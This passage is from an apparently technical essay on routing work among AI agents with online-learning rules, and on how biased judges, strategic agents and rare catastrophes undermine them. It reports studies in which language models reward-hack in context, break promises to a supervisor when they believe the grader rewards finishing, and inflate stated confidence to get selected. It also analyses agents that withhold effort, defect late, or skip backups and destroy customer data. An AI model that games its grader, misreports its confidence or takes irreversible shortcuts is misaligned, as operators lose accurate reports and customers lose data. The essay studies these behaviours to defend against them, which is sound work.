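Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *OrcaRouter*, use full feedback before launch and bandit feedback afterward. They first run every model in a pool of ten on a set of prompts and fit a formula that predicts each model's score from 424 features of the prompt. After launch, the router can keep updating the formula for whichever model it uses. They tested the router on RouterArena, a public benchmark that combines accuracy and cost into one score.

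Four versions that learned only from bandit feedback scored between 69.8 and 70.7, about the same as the 70.3 from sending everything to the cheap model DeepSeek-chat. One of them sent 72.8% of tasks to a single model and used only about two of the ten models. The 5,000 training prompts gave each model an average of only 500 scores from which to fit 424 numbers.

The version that started with full feedback scored 72.1 and used all ten models. It also had extra training prompts, so full feedback may not be the only reason for these results. It was more accurate than DeepSeek-chat (75.5% against 70.3%) but cost ten times as much. When Bao and colleagues removed the prompt features, leaving one overall preference per model, the router sent everything to DeepSeek-chat, as would a simple orchestrator that always picks the agent with the best track record.

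The benchmark had a grader for every answer. In production, Bao and colleagues let the operator supply the quality score from a validator, a model acting as judge, or users, and any errors in that score will affect which agents the router chooses.

Many operators can't afford to score every task even once. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, assume that the router can buy scores for only m of its T tasks. At regular intervals, it picks the past prompt whose score would add the most information. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is at most

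- d × T / √m if each purchase reveals every model's score
- d × T × √(N/m) if it reveals only the score of the model that answered

where d is the number of features that describe a prompt. Scoring one task in a hundred therefore multiplies the limit by ten compared with scoring them all.

In a test with six models and 60,000 prompts, collecting 1,000 complete sets of scores (6,000 scores in all) led to a regret of 673, compared with 1,839 for 10,000 single scores. Some of the difference comes from exploration, which is needed only with single scores, but the result suggests that scores for different models on the same prompt are more useful than a larger number of scattered ones. Choosing which past prompts to score helped consistently with single scores but made little difference with complete sets, where it did slightly worse than scoring the current prompt when the budget was small.

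For their guarantee, Wei and colleagues explicitly assume that the feedback is "as good as that from humans". They allow a stronger language model to provide it, and they treat its errors as random noise that averages to zero. If the judge favors flattery, the theorem limits regret only as measured by the judge's scores. The test has the same limitation, because GPT-4 gave the scores and a version of GPT-4 had the highest win rate of the six models. That model may well have been the best, but the experiment can't show it independently of the judge. A small m helps in one way, because an operator who scores only 1,000 of 60,000 tasks may be able to pay people to check them properly.

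*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions in place of missing scores. A separate model, trained on benchmarks or old logs, estimates what some of the unused models would have scored. Good predictions reduce the need for exploration, but prediction errors add to the regret, and larger errors add more. A second version of the method therefore also runs an ordinary bandit learner that ignores the predictions, and shifts toward whichever learner is doing better. In the worst case, its regret is about the same as an ordinary bandit's.

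That safeguard protects against bad predictions, but a bad judge can make it distort good ones. Suppose the prediction model learned from carefully checked answers and correctly predicts 0.50 for the flatterer, while the judge keeps giving the flatterer 0.75. Sridhar and colleagues' method estimates each model's constant prediction error by comparing the predictions with the router's fitted scores, then subtracts it. Here it would treat the correct prediction as 0.25 too low and raise it toward 0.75. An operator using this method should log these corrections, because a large one for a single agent means that the predictions and the judge's scores differ for that agent, and the judge may be wrong.

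## Check whether the agents are really fixed

So far, the flatterer has behaved the same way whatever its weight. Several results depend on this. With ten fixed agents, reweighting can make a behavior at most ten times as common, and true value in the flatterer's pool stays between 0.50 and 0.70. Neither limit holds if the agents respond to their scores or weights. An operator should find out which of these descriptions fits each agent:

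- *Fixed.* The agent does the same work on a given task whatever its record.
- *Misreporting to gain weight.* The agent does the same work but distorts what it reports, such as its confidence in an answer.
- *Changing once it has weight.* The agent does different work when it holds a large share of the tasks.

The last kind of change can happen without anyone planning it. An agent whose share of tasks rises from 10% to 90% gets nine times as many and may start to time out.

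### Frozen parameters and changing behavior

A language model's output depends on its parameters and its *context*, the text it receives along with the task. An orchestrator that never trains a model can still change the model's behavior by putting scores, weights or past answers into the context.

Pan and colleagues studied one form of this in 2024 and called it *in-context reward hacking*. Chen, Chen and colleagues explain in *COBALT* (2026) that this happens when a model revises its work in response to imperfect feedback and moves away from the behavior its developers wanted, without any change to its parameters. Their experiment used programming problems with a few public tests. They swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so that no correct program could pass either one, then showed the model one failing test per turn.

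All six models tested got worse over the turns, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 tended to change its program to fit the latest test and change it back when a correct test appeared. Claude more often accumulated errors, although it kept improving when the tests were correct. Most models rarely used crude tricks such as hard-coding the expected output. More often, a model treated its first reading of the problem as mistaken and solved a different problem. This is evaluator exploitation within a single agent, and an orchestrator that shows its agents their failed tests could cause it even without reweighting them.

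Whether models also learn from a numerical score alone is less clear. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model its earlier answers to a task, each with a numerical reward, and asked it to try again. As the record grew, its answers improved on number puzzles, creative writing, simulated science experiments and competition mathematics. Song and colleagues conclude that the model performs reinforcement learning as it reads.

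Kwon, Koh and colleagues also found improvement but dispute this explanation in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026). The improvement hardly changed when they kept the past answers but reversed the rewards, made them random or removed them. They also tested 360 combinations of model and problem, using six small and mid-size models. Past answers helped in 147 of these, but correct rewards did better than both reversed and random ones in only 14.

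The past answers had a larger effect. Putting ten of them in the context without rewards raised the share of new answers that matched one of the ten from 16.3% to 34.3%. The increase was larger for the worst past answer than for the best one. Removing scores from an agent's context may therefore do little to keep its behavior fixed if its old answers remain.

How long the text lasts also matters. Wahi points out that a misleading instruction in shared memory can affect a whole class of later answers, while a misleading explanation in one conversation may spoil just one. *ROUNDTABLE POLICY* avoids part of the problem because the models that write the answers don't need to see the recorded means.

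### Models that side with their grader

A model can also respond to its scorer without seeing a score, if it has beliefs about what the scorer rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed such beliefs. They took checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped.

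Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, even though it needed that tool to finish. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. Harmless choices of coding style showed a similar trend. During training, the models increasingly followed what they believed the grader preferred over the preferences of users, leadership or the law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

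These models were unfinished, and they acquired their beliefs through training rather than from a prompt. Højmark and colleagues didn't use prompts for this because a capable model may disbelieve what it reads there or recognize a test. In one of their examples, an o3 checkpoint was asked for an odd number, but the prompt also noted that the grader rewarded even ones, and the checkpoint gave an even number. In another, GPT-5.5 treated a similar conflict as a test and did what the user asked.

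An agent's record in a pool may predict its behavior only under the judge that produced the record. If an operator replaces a judge that rewards honesty with one that rewards finished tasks, and the agent learns of the change, it may start breaking promises, even after keeping them for a thousand rounds.

### How Hedge can reward a false report

Some orchestrators ask agents for a probability, such as the chance that an answer is correct or that a software release will fail. They often grade it with a *proper scoring rule*, under which an agent gets its highest expected score by reporting what it believes. The quadratic rule is the usual example:

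score = 1 − (report − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. But an agent that is trying to gain weight has a different aim from one that is trying to score well, and the two can conflict.

The conflict is easiest to see when the top scorer takes everything. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is the best forecaster but can't win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. If she reports 1 instead, she wins half the time. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, also admitted to skewing their predictions.

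Hedge creates a milder version of the same incentive. Suppose ten agents with equal weights forecast whether a release will fail. Nine report a failure probability of 0, and the tenth believes it is 0.5. The learning rate is 1, which is high but makes the effect visible.

| Tenth agent's report | Weight if the release fails | Weight if it doesn't | Average weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
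| 0.50 (honest) | 19.0% | 8.0% | 13.5% | 0.75 |
| 0.76 | 22.2% | 5.9% | 14.0% | 0.68 |

The false report lowers the agent's average score but raises its average weight, because dividing by Z makes the weight gained per point depend on how the other agents did. A small gain in score raises an agent's weight w by about η × w × (1 − w) times that gain. With an honest report, this increase is about twice as large after a failure, when all nine rivals have scored 0, as after a success. So the agent gains weight on average by doing better after failures, even though it does worse after successes.

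At a learning rate of 0.1, the best report is 0.52, and it adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point to the agent's average weight. Frongillo and colleagues prove more generally that under Follow the Regularized Leader, the family that includes Hedge, any report far from an agent's belief is worse for the agent than some other report, whatever the other agents do. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) gives the distance between report and belief as proportional to 1/√T for Hedge tuned to a run of T rounds. The result covers agents that care about being chosen in any later round, and regret measured on the agents' actual beliefs still grows no faster than the usual √T.

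### A linear update removes the incentive

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, remove the incentive completely for an agent that cares only about its weight in the next round. Their rule, Weighted-Score Update (WSU), is

new wᵢ = wᵢ × (1 + η × (sᵢ − weighted average score))

This is the replicator equation, used as the exact rule and not as an approximation to Hedge. The new weights already sum to one, so the rule doesn't need to divide by Z. The agent's own score also enters the weighted average, with weight wᵢ, so its total effect on the agent's new weight is

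η × wᵢ × (1 − wᵢ) × sᵢ

The coefficient of sᵢ is fixed before the round and doesn't depend on the outcome. The agent therefore maximizes its expected weight by maximizing its expected score, and under a proper scoring rule it does that by reporting honestly. In the release example with η = 0.5, the tenth agent's average weight is 11.1% if it reports honestly and 10.8% if it reports 0.76.

Freeman and colleagues derive the rule, WSU, from betting. Each agent stakes a fraction η of its weight in every round, and the agents divide the stakes according to their scores. With N agents, T rounds and η = √(ln N / T), score regret is at most 2 × √(T × ln N), or 96 for ten agents over 1,000 rounds. The best limit for Hedge in the same case is 34. On forecasts of 267 American football games, WSU had nearly the same regret as a standard rule without the honesty guarantee, but Hedge did better than both.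 All the rules received the same forecasts, so the comparison doesn't measure any benefit from more honest forecasts.

With bandit feedback, Freeman and colleagues use estimated scores, as Exp3 does, and add some random picks. Their limit on regret grows as T^(2/3). *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) shows that regret under this rule grows that fast in the worst case, however the rule is tuned. A small correction to the estimates reduces the growth to about √(N × T) and keeps the update linear. The paper also gives a rule that uses the observed scores directly, without dividing by the probability of picking the agent. For ten agents and a million tasks, that rule's limit on regret is about 33,000 points, compared with 143,000 for Freeman and colleagues' rule.

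An agent that plans further ahead can still gain from misreporting under WSU, because its report changes the next round's weights, which affect the weighted average in every later round. Freeman and colleagues found only negligible gains in their examples.

*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) closes even this gap. Before each task, its rule runs a new lottery for every past round. Each lottery draws one agent at random and gives it a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4, where a lower loss means a better score. The agent with the fewest points gets the task. Reporting honestly gives an agent its lowest chance of a penalty in every lottery, and so its best chance of being chosen in any later round.

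Keeping agents exactly honest raises regret to about √(T × N), up to a logarithm, compared with √(T × ln N) for Hedge. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no exactly honest method can do better, but they haven't proved it. With bandit feedback, their limit on regret is about T^(2/3) × N^(1/3). Their proof also assumes that agents regard the rounds as unrelated, which may be wrong when one customer sends a series of similar tasks.

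Orchestrators that pick several agents at once need different rules. Treating every possible team as a single agent works in principle, but ten agents already form 120 teams of three. Sadeghi and Fazel instead add random noise to each agent's record and pick the top few. They prove that this keeps agents approximately honest when the noise follows a Laplace distribution, and find that the more familiar Gaussian noise does not.

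### Do language models misreport?

Language models can change their reported confidence when told that it affects selection. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had language models answer questions and state their confidence. It then kept the answers and evidence fixed and asked for the confidence again, this time explaining that the most confident agents would be selected. Reported confidence rose by 0.218 on average compared with a neutral repeat of the question, and 95.8% of the agents that could cross the selection cutoff did so.

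Adding a proper scoring rule cut the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. To see why, suppose being selected is worth b, and overstating confidence by d lowers the expected payoff from the score by η × d², where η is now the weight of the score in the payoff. An agent that can get selected by overstating gains from doing so whenever b is greater than η × d². If b is 0.1 and η is 1, an agent just below the cutoff gains from any exaggeration up to about 0.32 that gets it selected. A larger η narrows this range but can't eliminate it, because a tiny exaggeration can secure the full benefit of selection while barely lowering the expected score.

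Zhou and colleagues' remedy subtracts the value of being selected from the agent's payoff. When the models also had a tool that calculated their expected payoff for each possible report, the share of agents crossing the cutoff fell from 75.3% to about 2%. A variant that also deducts the value of the opportunities each agent takes from others brought the share below 1%. Both versions need an accurate figure for what selection is worth to the agent. An operator can supply that figure when the payoff is a number in a prompt, but would have to guess if a model had its own reasons for wanting more work.

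The experiment shows that models respond to a stated incentive, but not that they would look for one. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) adds that the rule's complexity matters. Models knew all of one another's preferences and submitted rankings to an allocation rule. Models that misreported got better matches under a simple, easily manipulated rule, but misreporting under a more complicated rule often left them worse off, even when a well-chosen false report would have helped.

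### Honesty toward a biased judge

All of these guarantees concern the outcome that the scorer records. Suppose an agent reports the probability that each of its answers is right. Its answers are right 50% of the time, but the judge marks them right 75% of the time because of their tone. If the agent reports 0.50, its average quadratic score is 0.75, and if it reports 0.75, its average score is 0.81. WSU therefore rewards the agent for predicting the judge's verdict, and the operator gets forecasts that are well calibrated to that verdict rather than to whether the answers are right.

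WSU also doesn't slow the flatterer, which gains weight because the judge overrates its answers, not because it misreports anything. With a learning rate of 0.1, the flatterer holds half the weight after about 440 rounds under both WSU and Hedge. A truthful rule is worth its drawbacks when there is a reliable record of outcomes, such as whether a release failed.

### The history another choice would have produced

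Ordinary regret compares the orchestrator's total score with the best single agent's total, using the scores the agents received. If agents react to the orchestrator's choices, a different policy would have produced different scores. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposed *policy regret* for this situation. It compares the orchestrator's total with what an agent would have scored if the orchestrator had used it from the start.

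Ordinary regret and policy regret can differ greatly. Suppose one coding agent always scores 0.70. Another keeps notes on the client's software and scores 0.90 if it also did the previous task, but only 0.50 if it has to start again. An orchestrator that gives all 1,000 tasks to the steady agent earns 700. With that history held fixed, the note-taking agent would have scored 0.50 on each task, so ordinary regret is zero. If the orchestrator had used the note-taking agent from the start, it would have earned about 900, so policy regret is about 200. Even full feedback wouldn't reveal this gap if the note-taking agent were tested without its notes on every task.

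Arora and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T if agents may react to the whole history. For example, a supplier might permanently withdraw its best model because the first task went to a competitor, and the orchestrator could do nothing later to get it back. If agents react only to a limited number of recent rounds, the orchestrator can hold each choice for a block of tasks and update once per block. In blocks of 20, the note-taking agent would average 0.88 and win easily. But because updates are less frequent, a rule whose ordinary regret grows as √T ends up with policy regret that grows faster, as T^(2/3).

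### Agents that keep part of the value

Agents can also hold back effort. A company that supplies a model might save money by quietly giving it less time to think, then restore the time if the model's share of the work fell. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this kind of behavior. In the paper's model, the agent that gets a task produces some value, passes part of it to the orchestrator and keeps the rest. Each agent tries to keep as much as possible over the whole run.

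Every rule with low regret in the adversarial setting, including Exp3, can provably do very badly when agents choose how much to deliver. For some pools, the agents have strategies that leave the orchestrator with almost nothing, and no agent can gain much by changing its own strategy. Suppose two agents could each deliver work worth 0.80 per task but deliver only 0.02. If one offers more, the other can match it, so neither keeps a larger share of the tasks for long. The orchestrator loses 0.78 per task, but its regret is zero because the best single agent also delivered only 0.02, so the low-regret guarantee still holds.

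Braverman and colleagues also give a rule that avoids this. It works much like an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the orchestrator gets roughly the average value of the second-best agent. If the best two agents can produce 0.90 and 0.80, the orchestrator gets about 0.80 per task. A pool therefore needs at least two good agents whose suppliers really compete.

Other bandit rules are robust to a different kind of manipulation. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2020) studies agents that want to be picked as often as possible and can inflate their own scores by a limited total amount, B. Three common rules designed for steady average scores have regret of at most the order of B or N × ln T, whichever is larger, however the agents time the inflation. This is consistent with the earlier result, because these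 agents falsify scores within a budget, while Braverman's can withhold value in every round.

### An agent that defects late

Suppose the scorer is accurate and the learning rate is 0.1. Nine agents score 0.70 in every round. A tenth scores 0.75 for 1,000 rounds and then drops to 0, perhaps because its supplier replaced the model or because the agent behaves differently once it has most of the work.

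By round 1,000, the tenth agent leads each of the others by 50 points, and Hedge gives it 94% of the weight. After the drop, its lead shrinks by 0.70 points per round. It keeps more than half the weight for another 40 rounds, and the pool loses about 29 points compared with using one of the other nine. If the agent had behaved well for 10,000 rounds, it would have kept more than half the weight for about 680 rounds, and the pool would have lost about 480 points.

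The agent's 1,000 good rounds offset most of these losses. In those rounds it brought the pool 27.5 points more than one of the other nine agents would have, so the net loss is only about 1.5 points. Hedge's guarantee works as intended here, and a late defector can do little more than cancel out its past contribution. This holds only if the harm fits on the scoring scale, which a single catastrophic failure would not, and the judge notices the change. If the judge kept giving the agent 0.75, its weight would keep rising.

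An operator can shorten the recovery by *discounting* old scores. Before adding each new score, the orchestrator multiplies every agent's total by a number slightly below 1. If that number is 0.999, a score counts for about a third as much after 1,000 rounds, and if it is 0.99, the same drop takes about 100 rounds.

| Discount per round | Share at round 1,000 | Further rounds above half | Points gained before the drop | Points lost after it |
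|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40 | 27.5 | 29 |
| 0.999 | 72% | 13 | 21 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 15% | 0 | 7 | 2 |

In this example, a mild discount does best overall, but discounting has a drawback when the better agent never defects. In that case, plain Hedge loses at most about 23 points compared with using that agent alone, however long the run. With a discount of 0.99, the agent's lead can't exceed 5 points, its share stays near 15%, and the pool loses about 42 points in every 1,000 rounds. With a discount of 0.999, the pool eventually loses about 3 points per 1,000 rounds. Regret against a fixed best agent therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds under any constant discount.

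A short memory also makes luck matter more. If the scorer only passes or fails each answer and the discount is 0.99, chance typically moves the gap between two agents' totals by about 4.5 points, almost as much as the better agent's lead.

Discounting also makes past bad behavior count for less. Suppose the tenth agent scores 0 for 40 rounds and then returns to 0.75. With a discount of 0.99, it is then about 20 points behind each of the others and catches up after about 160 good rounds. Without discounting, making up 20 points would take 400 rounds. An agent that alternated between good and bad periods could exploit this, so an operator who discounts scores should also keep the full record and check it before an agent regains a large share of the work.

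## Look for harms that a score history cannot show

An agent can be fixed, honest and correctly graded on nearly every task and still be the wrong one to favor. Suppose the pool maintains customers' databases. Nine agents back up the data before every change, which makes some jobs late, and each averages 0.70. A tenth skips the backup and averages 0.75. The judge is right to score it higher, because customers do prefer the faster work. But in one task out of 5,000, the tenth agent destroys a database that nobody can restore, which is a loss of 1,000 points.

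That is an expected loss of 0.20 per task, four times the agent's gain of 0.05. Until the first database is lost, the scores show only the gain. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights follow the same path as in the flatterer's pool, and the tenth agent has 94% of the work by round 1,000. By then it has done about 551 tasks, and there is a 90% chance that none of them lost a database. If none did, the operator is 28 points better off and has seen nothing go wrong. Over 10,000 rounds, the chance of losing at least one database is 85%.

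Even a lost database may barely change the weights. If the scoring scale stops at 0, a destroyed database gets the same score as a useless answer. The agent's lead over each rival shrinks by 0.70, and it makes that up in 14 rounds. Its long-run average is 0.74985, still the best in the pool, so Hedge will keep favoring it however many databases it destroys. A scale that went down to −1,000 would remove the agent immediately after it destroyed its first database, but would not prevent that first loss.

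### How much a clean record proves

If an agent fails with probability p on each task, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence, about 3/n. After 1,000 clean tasks, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

The operator needs a much lower rate than that. If the other agents never fail, the tenth agent is worth using only when its failure rate is below its gain per task divided by the loss from one failure. For a gain of 0.05 and a loss of 1,000, the break-even rate is 1 in 20,000.

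| Loss from one failure | Break-even rate | Clean tasks needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 200 | 600 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |

Many acceptable agents would not pass this test. An agent that fails at half the break-even rate has only a 22% chance of completing 60,000 tasks without a failure, and a single failure raises the number of tasks needed to about 95,000. The calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones and that the agent stays the same, so it does not cover the policies in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiments that failed outside the scored tasks, or an agent that defects late.

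Reweighting also gives the operator the most evidence about the agent it favors. After 1,000 rounds, each careful agent has done about 50 jobs for customers, so its clean record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. The tenth agent is the most dangerous in the pool, but its 551 clean jobs lower that limit to 0.54%, so it looks like the safest choice.

### Fund managers with a borrowed record

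Investors also face this problem when they give more money to fund managers with good records, because a manager can build a good record by taking a risk that rarely leads to a loss. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) analyzes how much of the pay meant for skilled managers an unskilled one can collect this way.

An unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one using only fair bets. Suppose the skilled manager beats the market by 5% every year. Each year, the unskilled manager can place a bet that wins 5% with probability 1/1.05, or about 95%, and otherwise loses everything. The bet is fair because its average gain is zero. But the chance of winning ten years in a row is 1/1.05¹⁰, or 61%, and a manager who does so has the same record as the skilled one. In a summary of Foster and Young's argument, Marginal Revolution's *Hedge fund wizards* (2008) describes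 a practical version, which is to sell put options. The seller collects a fee and has to pay out if the market falls far enough.

Withholding the manager's bonus until the tenth year doesn't help much, since 61% of imitators would still collect it in full. Foster and Young show that imitators can still take substantial amounts even if contracts also claw back bonuses or penalize poor performance. They conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones "solely on the basis of their returns histories". This result applies when investors see the returns but not the positions behind them, so other evidence could still tell the two apart. Foster and Young argue that pay reforms need to come with transparency about positions and strategies.

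Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, shows how convincing such a record can look. His invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners, only sells put options on the S&P 500 that pay out if the index falls by more than about 7%. At actual market prices from 1992 to 1999, the fund would have returned 2,721%, against 367% for the index, and lost money in 6 of the 96 months, against 36 for the index. Lo also warns that seeing a fund's positions may not be enough to reveal the risk. A second invented fund takes the same kind of risk by trading the underlying shares, and its weekly holdings look like an ordinary strategy of buying when prices fall.

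Adjusting the record for risk can make matters worse. The usual measure, the Sharpe ratio, divides a fund's average return above the safe interest rate by the standard deviation of its returns. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) shows how a manager with no skill can maximize this ratio. The best strategy produces steady, modest profits and an occasional crash, because steady profits keep the standard deviation low until the crash. A Dallas hedge fund that had reportedly claimed the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998 appears to have relied partly on selling put options. One investor, a Chicago art museum, lost nearly $43 million, according to the paper.

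The same researchers later described a measure that managers can't manipulate in this way, in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). It resembles the average satisfaction of an investor who dislikes large losses much more than small ones. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, gives the formula, which for annual returns is

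1/(1 − γ) × ln(average of (1 + excess return)^(1 − γ))

where γ sets how strongly the investor dislikes risk, and is often 3. Suppose a fund beats the safe rate by 5% in nine years and loses 30% in the tenth. Its average excess return is +1.5%, but its score by this measure is −1.0%, worse than leaving the money in the bank. The measure can only penalize losses that have happened, however. After nine good years, the imitator and the skilled manager still have the same score. Maillard also finds that the penalty for rare losses is small when returns don't vary much.

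Researchers disagree somewhat about how long the deception can last. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, find that hidden rare risk is the best way to fake skill even when a manager can choose any gamble. But its effect on investors' beliefs fades in the long run, so they propose contracts that delay pay by an amount that depends on cumulative performance. Foster and Young's *A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns* suggests that the long run can be longer than a career. It offers a test that options strategies can't game, because someone making only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the money by 20. A manager who beats the market by 5% a year needs 62 years to do that. The 3/n rule gives the same 62 years for a bet that fails about once in 21 years.

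### Agents are not fund managers

Investors and orchestrators both judge by results, and the best results may come from a manager or agent whose large loss hasn't happened yet. This can happen without anyone intending it. The tenth agent may skip backups because its developers trained it to finish quickly, and Hedge rewards it the same way it would reward an agent that skipped them to cheat.

The theorem itself doesn't carry over so easily. An unskilled manager can copy almost any record because financial markets offer bets of almost any size. Database work has no such market, so skipping a backup saves a set amount of time and adds a set amount of risk, and many reckless shortcuts don't improve the score at all. The Sharpe ratio is also a poor match for Hedge, which adds up scores and ignores how much they vary. The ratio becomes relevant if an operator rewards consistency, because an agent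 with a hidden rare failure will usually look very consistent.

Operators have a large advantage over investors because they can copy an agent and run it again. An investor can't rerun a manager's last decade many times to see how often the fund collapses. But an agent with access to a customer's systems can do damage worth far more than its task, whereas an investor in an ordinary fund can lose only the investment.

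### Overconfident winners

Forecasting contests reward another form of hidden risk. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that forecasters who want to beat a rival should usually exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1. Alice, the best forecaster in Frongillo and colleagues' example, did this when she reported 1 but believed 0.5.

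Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) prove in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that no contest without a random element can always make honest forecasting strictly the best choice. One of their remedies is to hold a lottery for each event, with better odds for better forecasts, and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

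Fixed agents don't adjust their reports to beat a rival, but a short contest favors overconfident ones anyway. Suppose two agents forecast whether each answer in a series is right, and 90% of the answers are right. One agent always reports 0.90 and the other always reports 0.99. On any single answer, the overconfident agent has a 90% chance of scoring higher.

Weighting by accumulated *log score* reverses this. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened, so Hedge with a learning rate of 1 multiplies each agent's weight by that probability. Each right answer multiplies the overconfident agent's weight relative to its rival's by 1.1, and each wrong answer divides it by 10. After ten typical answers, nine right and one wrong, its relative weight has fallen to about a quarter of what it was. Agents that care about their weight still have some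 reason to exaggerate, but less. If an agent believes the probability is 0.80 and its only rival, which has equal weight, reports 0.50, the agent maximizes its average weight by reporting 0.83.

The log score also limits how much weight a reckless forecaster can gain from a clean record. Suppose one agent correctly puts the risk of destroying a database at 1 in 5,000 and a reckless one puts it at 1 in a million. After 1,000 clean tasks, the reckless agent has only 22% more weight than the accurate one, and a single lost database divides its relative weight by 200. By contrast, when the orchestrator scored the work itself, the agent that skipped backups had about 148 times the weight of each careful agent after 1,000 clean rounds, even at a learning rate of 0.1.

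This works only if the agents forecast the harm, and most orchestrators never request such forecasts. It also rewards agents for predicting a danger accurately, whether or not they avoid it. An agent that correctly gives a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster and then skips the backup will have an excellent log score. The operator therefore has to use the forecast to decide whether the job should go ahead.

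### Low stakes and catastrophes

Hedge's guarantee assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1. If their range has width M, the limit on regret is M times as large. For ten agents and 1,000 tasks, a scale from −1,000 to 1 raises the best limit from 34 points to about 34,000, which is enough to allow 34 destroyed databases at −1,000 points each. Bringing the limit below 0.05 points per task would take about 460 million tasks.

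Widening the scale also slows ordinary learning. The learning rate that gives the best limit shrinks by the same factor of M, so an agent with a real lead of 0.05 and no hidden risk would need about 324,000 rounds to get half the work. The guarantee is therefore useful to an operator only if it leaves out disasters.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano draws the relevant line in *Low Stakes Alignment*. A situation is *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behavior over a long period counts. Christiano's formal goal is to stay within a constant times

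ρ × k × √T

of the total value that an aligned system would produce over T decisions. Here ρ is the most that one decision can cost, and k is the delay before the system can learn from it. The limit means something only if ρ × k, the damage possible before a correction, is small compared with everything at stake. Delay therefore matters as much as size. A privacy leak that costs 2 points per task and goes unnoticed for 500 tasks has the same ρ × k as a 1,000-point loss that everyone notices at once.

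The regret argument applies only when the stakes are low and the objective is right. The flatterer's pool is low-stakes but still goes wrong because its judge is biased. The database pool has a good judge for everyday work, but a single mistake can do too much damage. Christiano separates the two problems so that he can work on finding a good objective first, and leaves catastrophes for separate treatment. He also points out that low stakes don't guarantee safety, since things can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

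Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the usual goal, average regret that shrinks to zero, allows any number of costly mistakes if they become rare enough. They replace the sum of scores with the product of each round's chance of avoiding catastrophe, which gives the chance of getting through every round safely. A system that avoids disaster with probability 0.9999 on each task has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 tasks safely, even though its average score is nearly perfect.

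Trial and error can't teach a learner to avoid irreversible mistakes, so in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor what to do. The basic idea is that it acts on its own in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. In general, a learner that rarely asks is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, the learner can eventually do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. An orchestrator could likewise send unfamiliar tasks to a person, whatever the agents' weights.

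### Searching for rare failures directly

Average scores are a poor guide to where rare failures occur. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran models on the same prompts many times and reports that models with comparable benchmark scores can differ in expected failures by an order of magnitude. Expected failures equal the failure rate times the number of queries, so a difference in failure rate too small to affect a ranking can lead to many more failures in a system that handles many queries.

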